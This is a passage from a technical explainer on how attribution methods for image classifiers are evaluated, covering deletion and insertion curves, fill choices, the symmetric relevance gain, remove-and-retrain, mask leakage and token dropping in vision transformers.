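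The shapes of the curves explain much of this. A deletion curve starts high and falls quickly, so most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the photograph is largely intact. In the four-region example, the first two steps supply 72 percent of the area. An insertion curve rises early and stays high, so its area builds up over many steps in which much of the photograph is still fill.

Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours whichever attribution method takes the fewest steps to produce an image like those the network was trained on. If the same methods do this well from any starting fill, the ranking will be stable across fills, but it will partly reflect how the network responds to a few patches of a photograph on an unfamiliar background. That response may have little to do with how the network classified the original image.

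That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the insertion ranking is wrong. A ranking depends on the differences between methods, while the 80 percent describes the total area. In the four-region example, the last two steps add 0.1 to both areas, so they don't affect the comparison. Settling the matter would require measuring how much of the gap between two methods comes from out-of-distribution pictures. Insertion rankings also varied more with the fill on the vision transformer than on the ResNet-50, so their stability isn't universal.

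### Forty setups and their rankings

The fill is one of several settings a researcher has to choose. Blücher and colleagues combined five fills, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s into 40 setups. In each setup, they used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank six attribution methods and a random order. Erasing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings. Erasing the least influential first, which is equivalent to an insertion test, produced 23.

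They illustrate the problem with three widely used methods, which the table lists from best to worst. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

| Order of erasure | Fill: patches from training images | Fill: diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential first | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
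| Least influential first | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. Changing either the fill or the direction of erasure alone moves it between first and last.

With the most disruptive fills, a random order ranked above established attribution methods in both directions, which resembles Wang and Wang's result with Grad-CAM. The fill's effect was most likely large enough to hide the differences the test was supposed to detect.

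Blücher and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by how much each test allows a method to improve on a random order. Scores run from 0 to 1. If random erasure with a disruptive fill gives an area of 0.2, a perfect deletion order can lower it by 0.2 at most, while a perfect insertion order could in principle raise it by 0.8. With a gentler fill and a random-order area of 0.8, the limits are reversed. When the possible improvement is small, all the methods score about the same and tiny differences decide the ranking.

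The experiments agree with this account. As the random-order area increased, the gaps between methods widened when the most influential regions were removed first (correlation 0.88) and narrowed when the least influential were removed first (−0.92). Deletion rankings were most consistent when the fill was gentler. When the least influential regions were removed first, a fill of medium strength worked best, because the fills that leave the most room for methods to differ also disrupt the network the most.

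### The area between the two curves

This trade-off led Blücher and colleagues to combine both directions in one measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). They express each result as an improvement on random order:

gain with most influential first = random-order area − area

gain with least influential first = area − random-order area

The random-order area has a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels when we add them:

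SRG = (area with least influential first) − (area with most influential first)

SRG is the area between the two curves. In the four-region example, if erasing the least important regions first gives scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the area under that curve is 0.4625. The gains over random order are 0.025 and 0.075. Their sum, 0.1, equals the difference between 0.4625 and the 0.3625 from erasing the most important regions first. A researcher can therefore calculate SRG without running any random orders, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Hama and colleagues prove the same for the area between insertion and deletion curves, even when the inputs interact.

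In the paper by Blücher and colleagues, the formal definition of the two areas has its labels reversed. It marks a higher value as better when the most influential regions are removed first, and a lower value as better when the least influential are removed first. The paper's diagram and its formula for SRG have the directions right.

Across the 40 setups, SRG reduced the number of different rankings to 7. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods or among those near the bottom. The scores also varied less. For LRP, the variance across setups was 0.0110 for the gain with the most influential regions first and 0.0128 for the gain in the other direction, but only 0.0005 for their sum. A fill that reduced LRP's gain in one direction evidently increased it in the other by nearly the same amount.

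### What the subtraction can't remove

SRG removes the random-order term from the formula, but both remaining areas come from images that contain the fill. Subtracting one area from the other cancels only effects that shift both curves equally.

Blur shows how a fill can shift one curve more than the other. If a photo shows a dog against a clear sky and a good ranking erases the dog first, blur may leave a recognisable brown shape, which keeps the score higher than grey would. Blurring the sky first changes almost nothing. Compared with grey, blur therefore raises the curve that should be low without necessarily raising the other one, and SRG shrinks. If a fill is so disruptive that erasing any region sends the score to zero, every order has the same area and every method gets an SRG of zero.

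Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills on 14,000 explanations. They found that its rankings still depended on the fill, and they describe it as no more stable than deletion or insertion alone. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' earlier result to the fills, arguing that the earlier study included none that remove information strongly.

That may be part of the answer, but the number of methods matters too. Seven methods form 21 pairs that could swap places, and 12 form 66, so adding methods of similar quality will produce more distinct rankings even if the scores are just as steady. The fills also overlapped, since both tests used the dataset's mean colour. The newer test added noise and several ways of scrambling an image, while the older one varied the number of regions and the network's training.

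The two results are compatible if SRG cancels much of the fill's effect for some sets of fills but not for others. A researcher who reports SRG under a single fill therefore can't assume that another fill would give the same ranking.

### When the method and the test share a fill

Some attribution methods erase regions themselves, so a test may favour a method that uses the same fill. Blücher and colleagues checked this with Shapley values, which require many erasures to calculate. They computed the values with four fills and tested each version with all four. In every comparison, the version whose fill matched the test's was the best or within 0.0015 of the best.

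The advantage was noticeable but did not change which kind of method won. In a test that used Telea's inpainting as the fill, Shapley values computed with the same inpainter had an SRG of 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour had 0.40. The best method of any other kind, LRP, had 0.35. But a gap of 0.07 could easily change the winner between two methods whose scores are closer together.

A concept test carries the same risk if a researcher greys out patches to find the "dog" region and then greys out that region to confirm it.

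### Choosing the settings that suit a method

There is no ground truth for which settings are right, so authors usually pick a setup that earlier papers have used. If several setups are acceptable and they favour different methods, an author can try them all and publish the one in which a preferred method does best. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could in principle promote any method this way. An author can do this without being dishonest, because someone who expects a method to work may see the setups in which it fails as badly configured.

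In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) set out to measure how much freedom this gives. They compared LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) under 18 combinations of three settings, all within the range of common practice: the fill (two kinds of noise, or blur), the number of pixels erased per step, and whether to rescale the attribution scores first.

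Changing only the fill altered which method scored best on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

An author could report the first column to favor saliency or the second to favor LRP. Both fills are standard, so a reviewer would have no obvious reason to object. Wickstrøm and colleagues found settings under which each of the three methods ranked first on a set of small chest X-rays.

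In another case, on MNIST, new settings cut all three scores by about 52 percent but left their order and relative gaps unchanged. Larger steps would have this effect if the area is a sum over steps, because there would be fewer terms to add. So raw areas from different setups aren't comparable, and a large fall in a method's score can mean very little.

Wickstrøm and colleagues' results were more consistent on ImageNet, where saliency had the best score in the original setup and in all three manipulated ones. But when they averaged each method's rank over all the settings, saliency came last on ImageNet, so it must have lost in other combinations. They searched for settings that improved a weighted contrast between scores, not directly for changes of rank. A search aimed at ranks might have found a different winner on ImageNet too.

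### What recent papers recommend reporting

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the average rank as a remedy. The researcher lists every acceptable combination of settings, ranks the methods in each, and reports each method's mean rank, so a method has to do well across many setups to rank first. Over all four of their datasets, LRP had the best average, 0.29 on a scale where lower is better, followed by Kernel SHAP at 0.31 and saliency at 0.41. These differences are small compared with the variation between settings, which was about 0.3 for Kernel SHAP and saliency. Averaging also requires much more computation, and the researcher still has to choose which settings to list, so they could fill the list with variants of a fill that suits them.

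Other proposals concern what to compare an area with. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) argues that a single area shows little about whether a ranking is good for a particular image, because the same area may be exceptional for one image, where most orders do badly, and average for another. The usual remedy is to subtract the area for one random order, but that order can happen to do unusually well or badly. The paper recommends subtracting the area for the reversed ranking instead. For a deletion test, this is again the area between the two curves, with the sign flipped.

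The researchers tested the idea on two small tables of data where they could try every possible order, 3,628,800 of them for the table with ten columns. On that table, comparing each ranking with its reverse put 85 percent of pairs of rankings in the same order as their original scores did. Random controls needed an average of more than six random orders to match this. The advantage also held on ImageNet when the researchers erased regions of 32 by 32 pixels, but it was much smaller when they erased single pixels.

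Comparing an order with its reverse takes little compute and shows whether the order matters, but not how strongly the model reacts to the fill. The random-order area reflects that reaction, and the subtraction removes it. An SRG of 0.1 could come from a fill that gives areas of 0.9 and 0.8, where the model keeps most of its confidence throughout, or from one that gives areas of 0.2 and 0.1, where it loses most of its confidence almost at once. Reporting both areas along with a random-order average distinguishes these cases.

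*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on optimising rankings for these curves, scores methods by insertion area minus deletion area and acknowledges that the result can be sensitive to the settings. A ranking optimised for a curve under one fill might score well because of how the model reacts to that fill, so a different kind of measure is useful. For its best methods, the paper also reports the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class.

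Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a ten-item reporting checklist, which they present as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. They name strong dependence on the baseline as the main limitation of insertion and deletion scores. Among other things, they ask authors to state:

- the exact output under study, such as a raw class score or a probability
- what counts as a feature, such as a pixel or a region
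- the fill, or the distribution from which it comes
- the number of samples and the random seeds
- at least one measure of how well the explanation reflects the model, and at least one of its stability
- the known weaknesses that apply to the setup

Such a list makes selectively chosen settings easier to spot, although it can't show which setups an author tried and left out. It also doesn't explicitly require a random-order control. Sarpong and Commey's worked example for an image classifier gives an insertion area of 0.74 without a random-order area for comparison. That would be a strong result if random order reached 0.40 under the same fill, but the explanation would add very little if random order reached 0.70.

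## Does retraining on erased images remove the bias?

Retraining on erased images removes much of the fill's effect, but it also replaces the network under test with a different one. An erased photograph is out of distribution for a network trained only on intact ones. A network also trained on many photographs with grey holes should learn that the grey carries no information, so any accuracy it still loses should come from the missing content.

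### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this remedy to compare attribution methods. They call it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on intact images, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10 percent of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
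3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train five such networks in total and average their accuracies.
5. Do the same with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels replaced.

As in a deletion test, a good ranking should make accuracy fall early. A deletion curve, however, comes from one unchanged network.

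The best argument for retraining comes from erasing pixels at random. A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs labelled 76.68 percent of the test photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, not far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The surviving tenth of a 224-by-224 photograph, about 5,000 pixels, is evidently enough to recognise most objects.

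So random erasure lowered accuracy by 76 points without retraining and by 13 with it. Missingness bias may not explain all of this 63-point difference. The original network's filters work on neighbouring pixels, and training on scattered pixels may produce filters that extract more information from them. The difference would then reflect both the harm done by the grey fill and the new network's better use of the remaining pixels.

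### A dataset with known answers

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which inputs were informative. Each example is a list of 16 numbers, built as

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + **ε**/10

The label depends only on whether *z* is positive. The fixed vector **a** has only four nonzero entries, so only four of the 16 numbers depend on *z*. The term **d***η* adds much larger noise, which all 16 share in different proportions, and **ε** adds a little separate noise to each.

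Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and erased the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would normally indicate a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the numbers had been erased and only the informative ones remained. They conclude that testing without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

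That is true if a ranking should show where the information about the label is. But the formula for the data implies that the original model does use the 12 "uninformative" numbers. Its weights are proportional to

*a*ᵢ − *c* *d*ᵢ, where *c* = (**a**·**d**) / (‖**d**‖² + 0.01)

For the 12 numbers, *a*ᵢ is zero, but the weight −*c* *d*ᵢ usually isn't. The model uses these numbers to cancel the shared noise, so erasing them brings the noise back and lowers accuracy. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four informative numbers alone. Both tests are correct here, but erasing without retraining measures how much this particular model depends on the 12 numbers, while retraining measures how well a model can do without them.

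### Most methods did no better than chance

In their full comparison, Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on photographs from ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or about 2,700 in total.

They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for both tests with 90 percent of each image replaced. Lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second.

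| Pixels ranked by | Top 90% replaced | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

The edge filter and the random order are controls that ignore the network. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes back only positive signals. All three basic methods did worse than random order on removal. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. Both did far better than every control, including on the other two collections.

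Hooker and colleagues consider keep-and-retrain the weaker test because most methods score about the same on it. It also reverses the ranking on ImageNet, where the two methods that did best on the removal test did no better than random on this one, while the basic methods beat random.

The shape of the erased area probably explains much of this. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to erase whole objects, while the other methods erased pixels scattered across the image. A network can learn to guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing object, such as a bird. When the selected pixels are kept instead of erased, scattered ones work better because they sample the whole scene.

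### Substitute cues and redundant features

The most basic objection to ROAR is that conclusions about the retrained model may not hold for the original. Jain and colleagues make this point, and Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) raise it for time series in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. If a network recognises dogs by their leashes, a new network trained on images with every leash erased will learn to use fur or ears instead. Its accuracy will hardly change, so leashes will seem not to matter, even though the original network depended on them.

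Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but correctly reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative. If the original network had ignored the erased pixels, it would label the erased images as accurately as the intact ones, and retraining would have a good chance of finding a similar network. When the retrained networks reach only 10 percent accuracy, the original must have used something in the erased area. But when that area covers 90 percent of the image, this is weak evidence about which part it used.

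Steady accuracy is harder to interpret, because the erased pixels may have been useless or the same information may be available elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of erasure and looking for a sudden fall when the last copy of the information is erased. This works only if the ranking places all the copies near the top. If the original network uses a dog's left eye and ignores the right one, a method that correctly reports this gets no credit while the right eye is visible, because the retrained network can use that eye instead.

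Hooker and colleagues also mention that redundant features make ROAR unsuitable for some models, such as a decision stump, which uses only one feature. If two features are equally predictive, erasing the one in use makes the retrained stump switch to the other, and a random ranking can then score better than the correct one. Recomputing the ranking after each round of training would fix this, but they judged that it would take too much computation at their scale and was unnecessary for deep networks.

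### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining also creates a problem that the unchanged network doesn't have, because the new network can learn to predict from the erased regions themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a task in which the network must report whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with grey. The retrained network then gets the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a very poor score.

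This is mask leakage. Rong and colleagues analyse it with mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures in bits how much knowing *A* reveals about *B*. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the erased image. Then

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can learn from, which roughly determines its accuracy. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the surviving pixels once the mask is known, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add once the erased image is known.

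In the left-or-right task, if both sides are equally common and the object is fully covered, the surviving pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. A grey fill makes the mask visible in the image, so knowing the mask separately adds 0 bits. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill made the hole undetectable, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

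The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80 percent of the images correctly, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) suggests that a version of ROAR for language models gives unstable results partly because it also leaks the correct label.

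Concept tests are especially prone to this problem. Erasing dogs along their outlines leaves dog-shaped holes, and a network trained on those images can learn to predict "dog" from the shape of the hole.

### Hiding the hole

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak with a fill that is harder to detect. They assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have a weight of 1/12 each. If the first four have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages.

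With retraining and the usual grey fill, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most important pixels were removed first was unrelated to their ranking when the least important were removed first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the method whose masks revealed the class almost 80 percent of the time moved from worst to best among the integrated-gradients variants, as expected from the leakage account.

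The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary for ranking attribution methods. For the two orders of erasure, rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.15 and 0.09 under grey fill, but 0.84 and 0.94 under the new fill. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call their method ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

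When two tests agree, there is less reason to spend an hour on the slower one, though both could still be wrong. The evidence also comes mostly from scattered missing pixels, which are easy to predict from their neighbours. If the erased object is a dog that fills half the picture, the same equations produce a smooth blur in the middle of a detailed scene, and a network could learn to recognise that blur as easily as a grey fill.

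### A bonus for large, smooth holes

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that an explanation can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. They start from the data processing inequality, which implies that altering an explanation without using the model can't add information about the model. Such an alteration should therefore never count as an improvement, but it can still improve the ROAR score.

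The proof uses an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1 at random, where the label equals the first input. An explanation that marks whichever input a model relies on scores poorly when the model relies on the second, because ROAR erases that input and the label can still be read from the first. An explanation that always marks the first input gets a perfect score, because ROAR then erases the only input that predicts the label. But this explanation is the same for every model, so it would not reveal that a model relies on the useless second input, which is a fault a researcher would want to find.

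Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in photographs. They smoothed attribution maps with either a slight blur or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Across 81 comparisons (three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of erasure), the blur improved the ROAR score in 76 and the maximum filter in 74. ROAD was no less susceptible, as the blur improved its score in 78 comparisons and the maximum filter in 76.

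Smoothing might sometimes improve an explanation legitimately. A noisy map can contain the right information but rank pixels poorly, and averaging neighbouring scores may improve the ranking. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they erased either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice uses any information about a model.

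| Area erased | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The random rectangle counts as an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. This makes it unclear how much of VarGrad's and SmoothGrad-Squared's performance comes from knowledge of the network, since Hooker and colleagues compared them with random pixels rather than random rectangles. On Birdsnap, their best method reduced accuracy to 5.20 percent at 90 percent erasure, about the same as the rectangle on CUB-200. At 50 percent erasure, it reduced accuracy to 16.29 percent, well below the rectangle's 28.15 percent, so its ranking of pixels probably contributes something. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ. A control that erased random areas of the same shape would show how much the ranking contributes.

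Song and colleagues advise reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its ROAR score, because in their experiments smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy between methods. They don't recommend abandoning ROAR.

### Shifting the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels at all. Each pixel is either kept whole or erased completely, and if any one of several pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, accuracy falls only once all of them are erased. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. An explanation that gives these pixels scores of 1 and 2 matches the difference better than one that gives them 2 and 1, but with either explanation both pixels must be erased before the images become indistinguishable, so ROAR gives the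 two explanations the same result.

GOAR treats the attribution scores as a direction and moves the whole image the opposite way by subtracting them from the pixel values. This leaves unnatural traces that a retrained network could use to identify the class, so a diffusion model then adds a little noise and removes it to make the image more natural. GOAR then trains a new network on the results. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than random, much as the basic methods do under ROAR.

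In one test, Park and colleagues drew lists of 64 numbers centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other, then mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct attribution scores. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave worse results for noisier scores. But each of the 64 numbers is almost enough to identify the class, so ROAR correctly measures how little information is lost when most of them are erased. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank pixels.

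GOAR doesn't suit a concept test, because subtracting attribution scores doesn't remove an object, such as a dog, from a photograph. It also relies on retraining, so its results describe the new network too.

### Training once on random erasures

ROAR needs new networks for every attribution method and every level of erasure. Training a single network on randomly erased images and using it for all the tests takes less compute. The network can't infer the class from where the random erasures fall, because their locations don't depend on the class.

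Jain and colleagues trained the retrained ResNet-50 mentioned earlier from scratch on images with half of their patches blacked out at random. Its predicted labels changed much less often under erasure than those of the standard ResNet-50. They present this as a form of ROAR, although ROAR erases the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest rather than random patches. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The results apply to the new model and show only that the ResNet-50 architecture doesn't make missingness bias inevitable.

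Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, stay closer to the original network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train from its existing weights. They divide each image into 16 patches and replace one random patch with zeros in half of the training images. In the test, they erase each patch in turn, record the drop in the class score, and check whether an attribution method ranks the patches in the same order as the drops.

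Testing one patch at a time keeps the test images just like the training images, but it also prevents the benchmark from detecting redundancy between patches. When fine-tuning and testing used the same fill, the benchmark's rankings of attribution methods barely depended on the choice of fill, with a correlation of 0.99 between zeros and noise and 0.96 between zeros and blur.

Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images slightly, from 76.12 to 76.92 percent. With the most damaging patch erased from each image, accuracy rose from 41.94 to 53.97 percent. The drop caused by erasing the patch therefore shrank by about a third, either because the fill disturbed the network less or because the network had learned to use other patches.

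The benchmark's results apply to the fine-tuned network, and Hesse and colleagues checked how closely it resembles the original. The two networks' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. They also picked random channels in the last convolutional layer and found that the images that activated each one most were more or less the same before and after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for tests of single units, but the images were compared by eye and were all intact.

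This design would need changes before it could be used to erase whole dogs. If a network is fine-tuned only on square holes, a test image with a dog-shaped hole is still out of distribution. Fine-tuning on dog-shaped holes cut from photographs of dogs would bring back mask leakage, which is why Hesse and colleagues rule out such masks. Cutting dog-shaped holes at random in photographs of every class might avoid both problems, but they didn't try it.

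Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also fine-tune a copy of the network on random erasures, but allow larger ones. They limit the share of the image that training can erase and apply the same limit during the test. Suppose an image has 200 patches, the limit is 10 percent, and an explanation marks 80 patches as important. A researcher who would normally erase half of the marked patches can then erase only 20 instead of 40. The researcher chooses those 20 at random from the 80 and measures how often the copy's answer becomes wrong.

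Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding more and more random errors to an existing explanation method, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, text and time series. The test shows that the score responds to added errors, but it can't show that the unaltered explanation was faithful to the original network.

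The limit also controls only how much is erased, not where. Training erases patches from anywhere in the image, while the test may erase all 20 from a single object, a pattern that is less common in training. If the 80 patches cover a dog, erasing 20 leaves three-quarters of the dog visible, so a network can still recognise it. The results also describe the fine-tuned copy rather than the original network.

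### Making the tested model the one in use

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual reason for retraining. They argue that it is clear why a particular trained model's output changed. The researcher replaced part of the input, and this is how that model responds to the replacement. A model trained on inputs with the replacement would be a different model.

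Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar erasures are a problem, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. A model's response to a fill it has never seen depends instead on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. In their example, a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative. Erasing the word replaces it with a special mask symbol that never appeared in the training for this task, so no data determined the model's answer.

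Their solution is to include random erasures when training the model people will actually use. Working with text, they add a copy of every example to each training batch, with 50 to 95 percent of its words or word fragments erased. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On texts with random parts erased, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models.

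Measured reliance also fell. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched randomly for the parts of a text whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 55.78 points in ordinary models and 31.62 in the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to how easily unfamiliar input pushes a model to extreme confidence. The special training may also have spread the models' reliance over more of the text.

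This is the only one of these designs in which the model tested is meant to be the model in use. It doesn't help someone studying an existing network, who would have to either correct the network's outputs without changing it or erase image regions in a way it already handles well.

### What is in the image and what the network used

Suppose two networks are trained to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which every dog wears a collar. One network uses only the collar and the other uses only the fur. A researcher then erases the collars from every photograph and trains new networks from scratch. The new networks learn to use the fur or the collar-shaped holes, and they are still accurate.

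A person made the marks and the new networks started from random weights, so the result would be the same whichever of the two original networks the researcher wanted to study. In ROAR, the original network does affect the result, but only through the ranking used to choose which pixels to erase.

Retraining from scratch therefore tests whether the rest of the image contains enough information to do the task, which is useful to know about a dataset. If accuracy collapses without the collars, any accurate network must be using them. But a particular network may depend on them entirely even if a retrained one stays accurate without them.

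The problem is worse for a single unit, because a network trained from scratch has no counterpart to channel 212 of the old one, and so no activation to compare. A fine-tuned network does have a channel 212, and a researcher can check that it responds to intact photographs as before. But this check is weakest when two features always appear together, which is also when it is most needed. If every dog has both a collar and fur, a unit could switch from detecting one to detecting the other during fine-tuning and still give the same activation for every intact photograph. Training on erased images encourages such a switch, because the network has to classify each image from whatever remains visible.

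## Can the bias be avoided without retraining?

In a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid the fill by deleting the erased region's tokens. A convolutional network needs a full grid of numbers, but changing how each layer handles the erased region has nearly the same effect. Other methods keep the fill and correct the model's output afterwards. All of these methods leave the tested network's weights unchanged, though none is entirely neutral.

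### How token dropping works

Jain and colleagues erase part of an image for a vision transformer as follows:

1. Cut the image into square patches and turn each one into a token.
2. Add a position code to each token, a list of numbers that records where its patch was.
3. Delete the tokens of all patches that overlap the erased region. The others keep their original position codes.
4. Run the attention layers on the remaining tokens and read off the class scores as usual.

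The last step works because attention accepts any number of tokens. A 224-by-224 image cut into 16-pixel patches has 196 tokens. If a dog touches 40 of these patches, removing their tokens leaves 156. Many models also add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute their answer from it. This token always stays, so the attention layers in these models receive 157 tokens instead of 197.

In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* to get a score *s*ᵢⱼ. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores, and uses the result to update token *i*:

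update = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Attention divides a weighted sum of the tokens' values by the sum of the weights, and both sums run over all the tokens present. A deleted token is missing from both, so it contributes nothing. A black patch still has a token with a key and a value, because the model adds a constant term and a position code even to a patch of zeros. If all the scores were equal, 40 black tokens out of 197 would receive about 20 percent of the weight. Even if their values were all zero, they would shrink the contribution of every other token by about a fifth, because their weights would still be in the second sum.

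Deletion does have a side effect. The weights must still add up to one, so the remaining tokens take over the weight that the dog's tokens had. Let *A* be the total weight on the dog's tokens, *D* the weighted average of their values, and *R* the weighted average of all the other values. The average before deletion is *A* · *D* + (1 − *A*) · *R*, and afterwards it is *R*, so

drop = *A* (*D* − *R*)

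With *A* = 0.4, *D* = 8 and *R* = 3, deleting the dog lowers the average from 5 to 3. The drop, *A*(*D* − *R*), has the same form as the drop for a linear unit, *w*(*x* − *b*), with the rest of the picture in place of the fill value *b*. Within a single layer, the effect of deletion therefore depends on how the dog's values differ from the average of the others, and there would be no effect if they matched.

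### Before the first layer, and whole patches only

The dog's tokens must be deleted before the first attention layer, because that layer mixes information between all the tokens. Deleting them later would leave traces of the dog in the tokens for the lawn and the owner's hands.

This mistake is easy to make with multimodal models, because a vision encoder processes the image before the language model receives the resulting tokens. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues block the language model's attention to image tokens that the encoder has already processed. In the comparison of fills described earlier, they blocked every image token, so no image content could leak through. But their scoring method also requires blocking only some of the tokens, and the rest may carry content from the blocked regions.

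*SpurLens* (2025), a paper on misleading cues in multimodal models, describes a stricter procedure that removes the patches and their position codes inside Qwen2-VL's vision encoder. Qwen2-VL uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels but later merges each two-by-two group into one token, so the smallest region a researcher can remove is 28 by 28 pixels.

An object's outline rarely follows the patch grid. Jain and colleagues delete a token if its patch overlaps the erased region, which removes the whole object but also some background. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a dog that fills 28 patches and half of each of 12 others covers 8,704 pixels, but deleting all 40 tokens removes 10,240, or 18 percent more. The excess can be proportionally much larger for small regions. Erasing a 14-by-14-pixel square that straddles the corner where four patches meet deletes all four tokens, which cover more than five times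 the square's area.

### What happened to the labels

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens of those patches for ViT-S. As more patches disappeared, ViT-S's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes, so their entropy remained high while that of ResNet-50's labels fell. ViT-S also kept its original label for much longer in all three orders of erasure. Three erased flatworm photographs had misled ResNet-50. ViT-S labelled two of them flatworm and the third sea slug.

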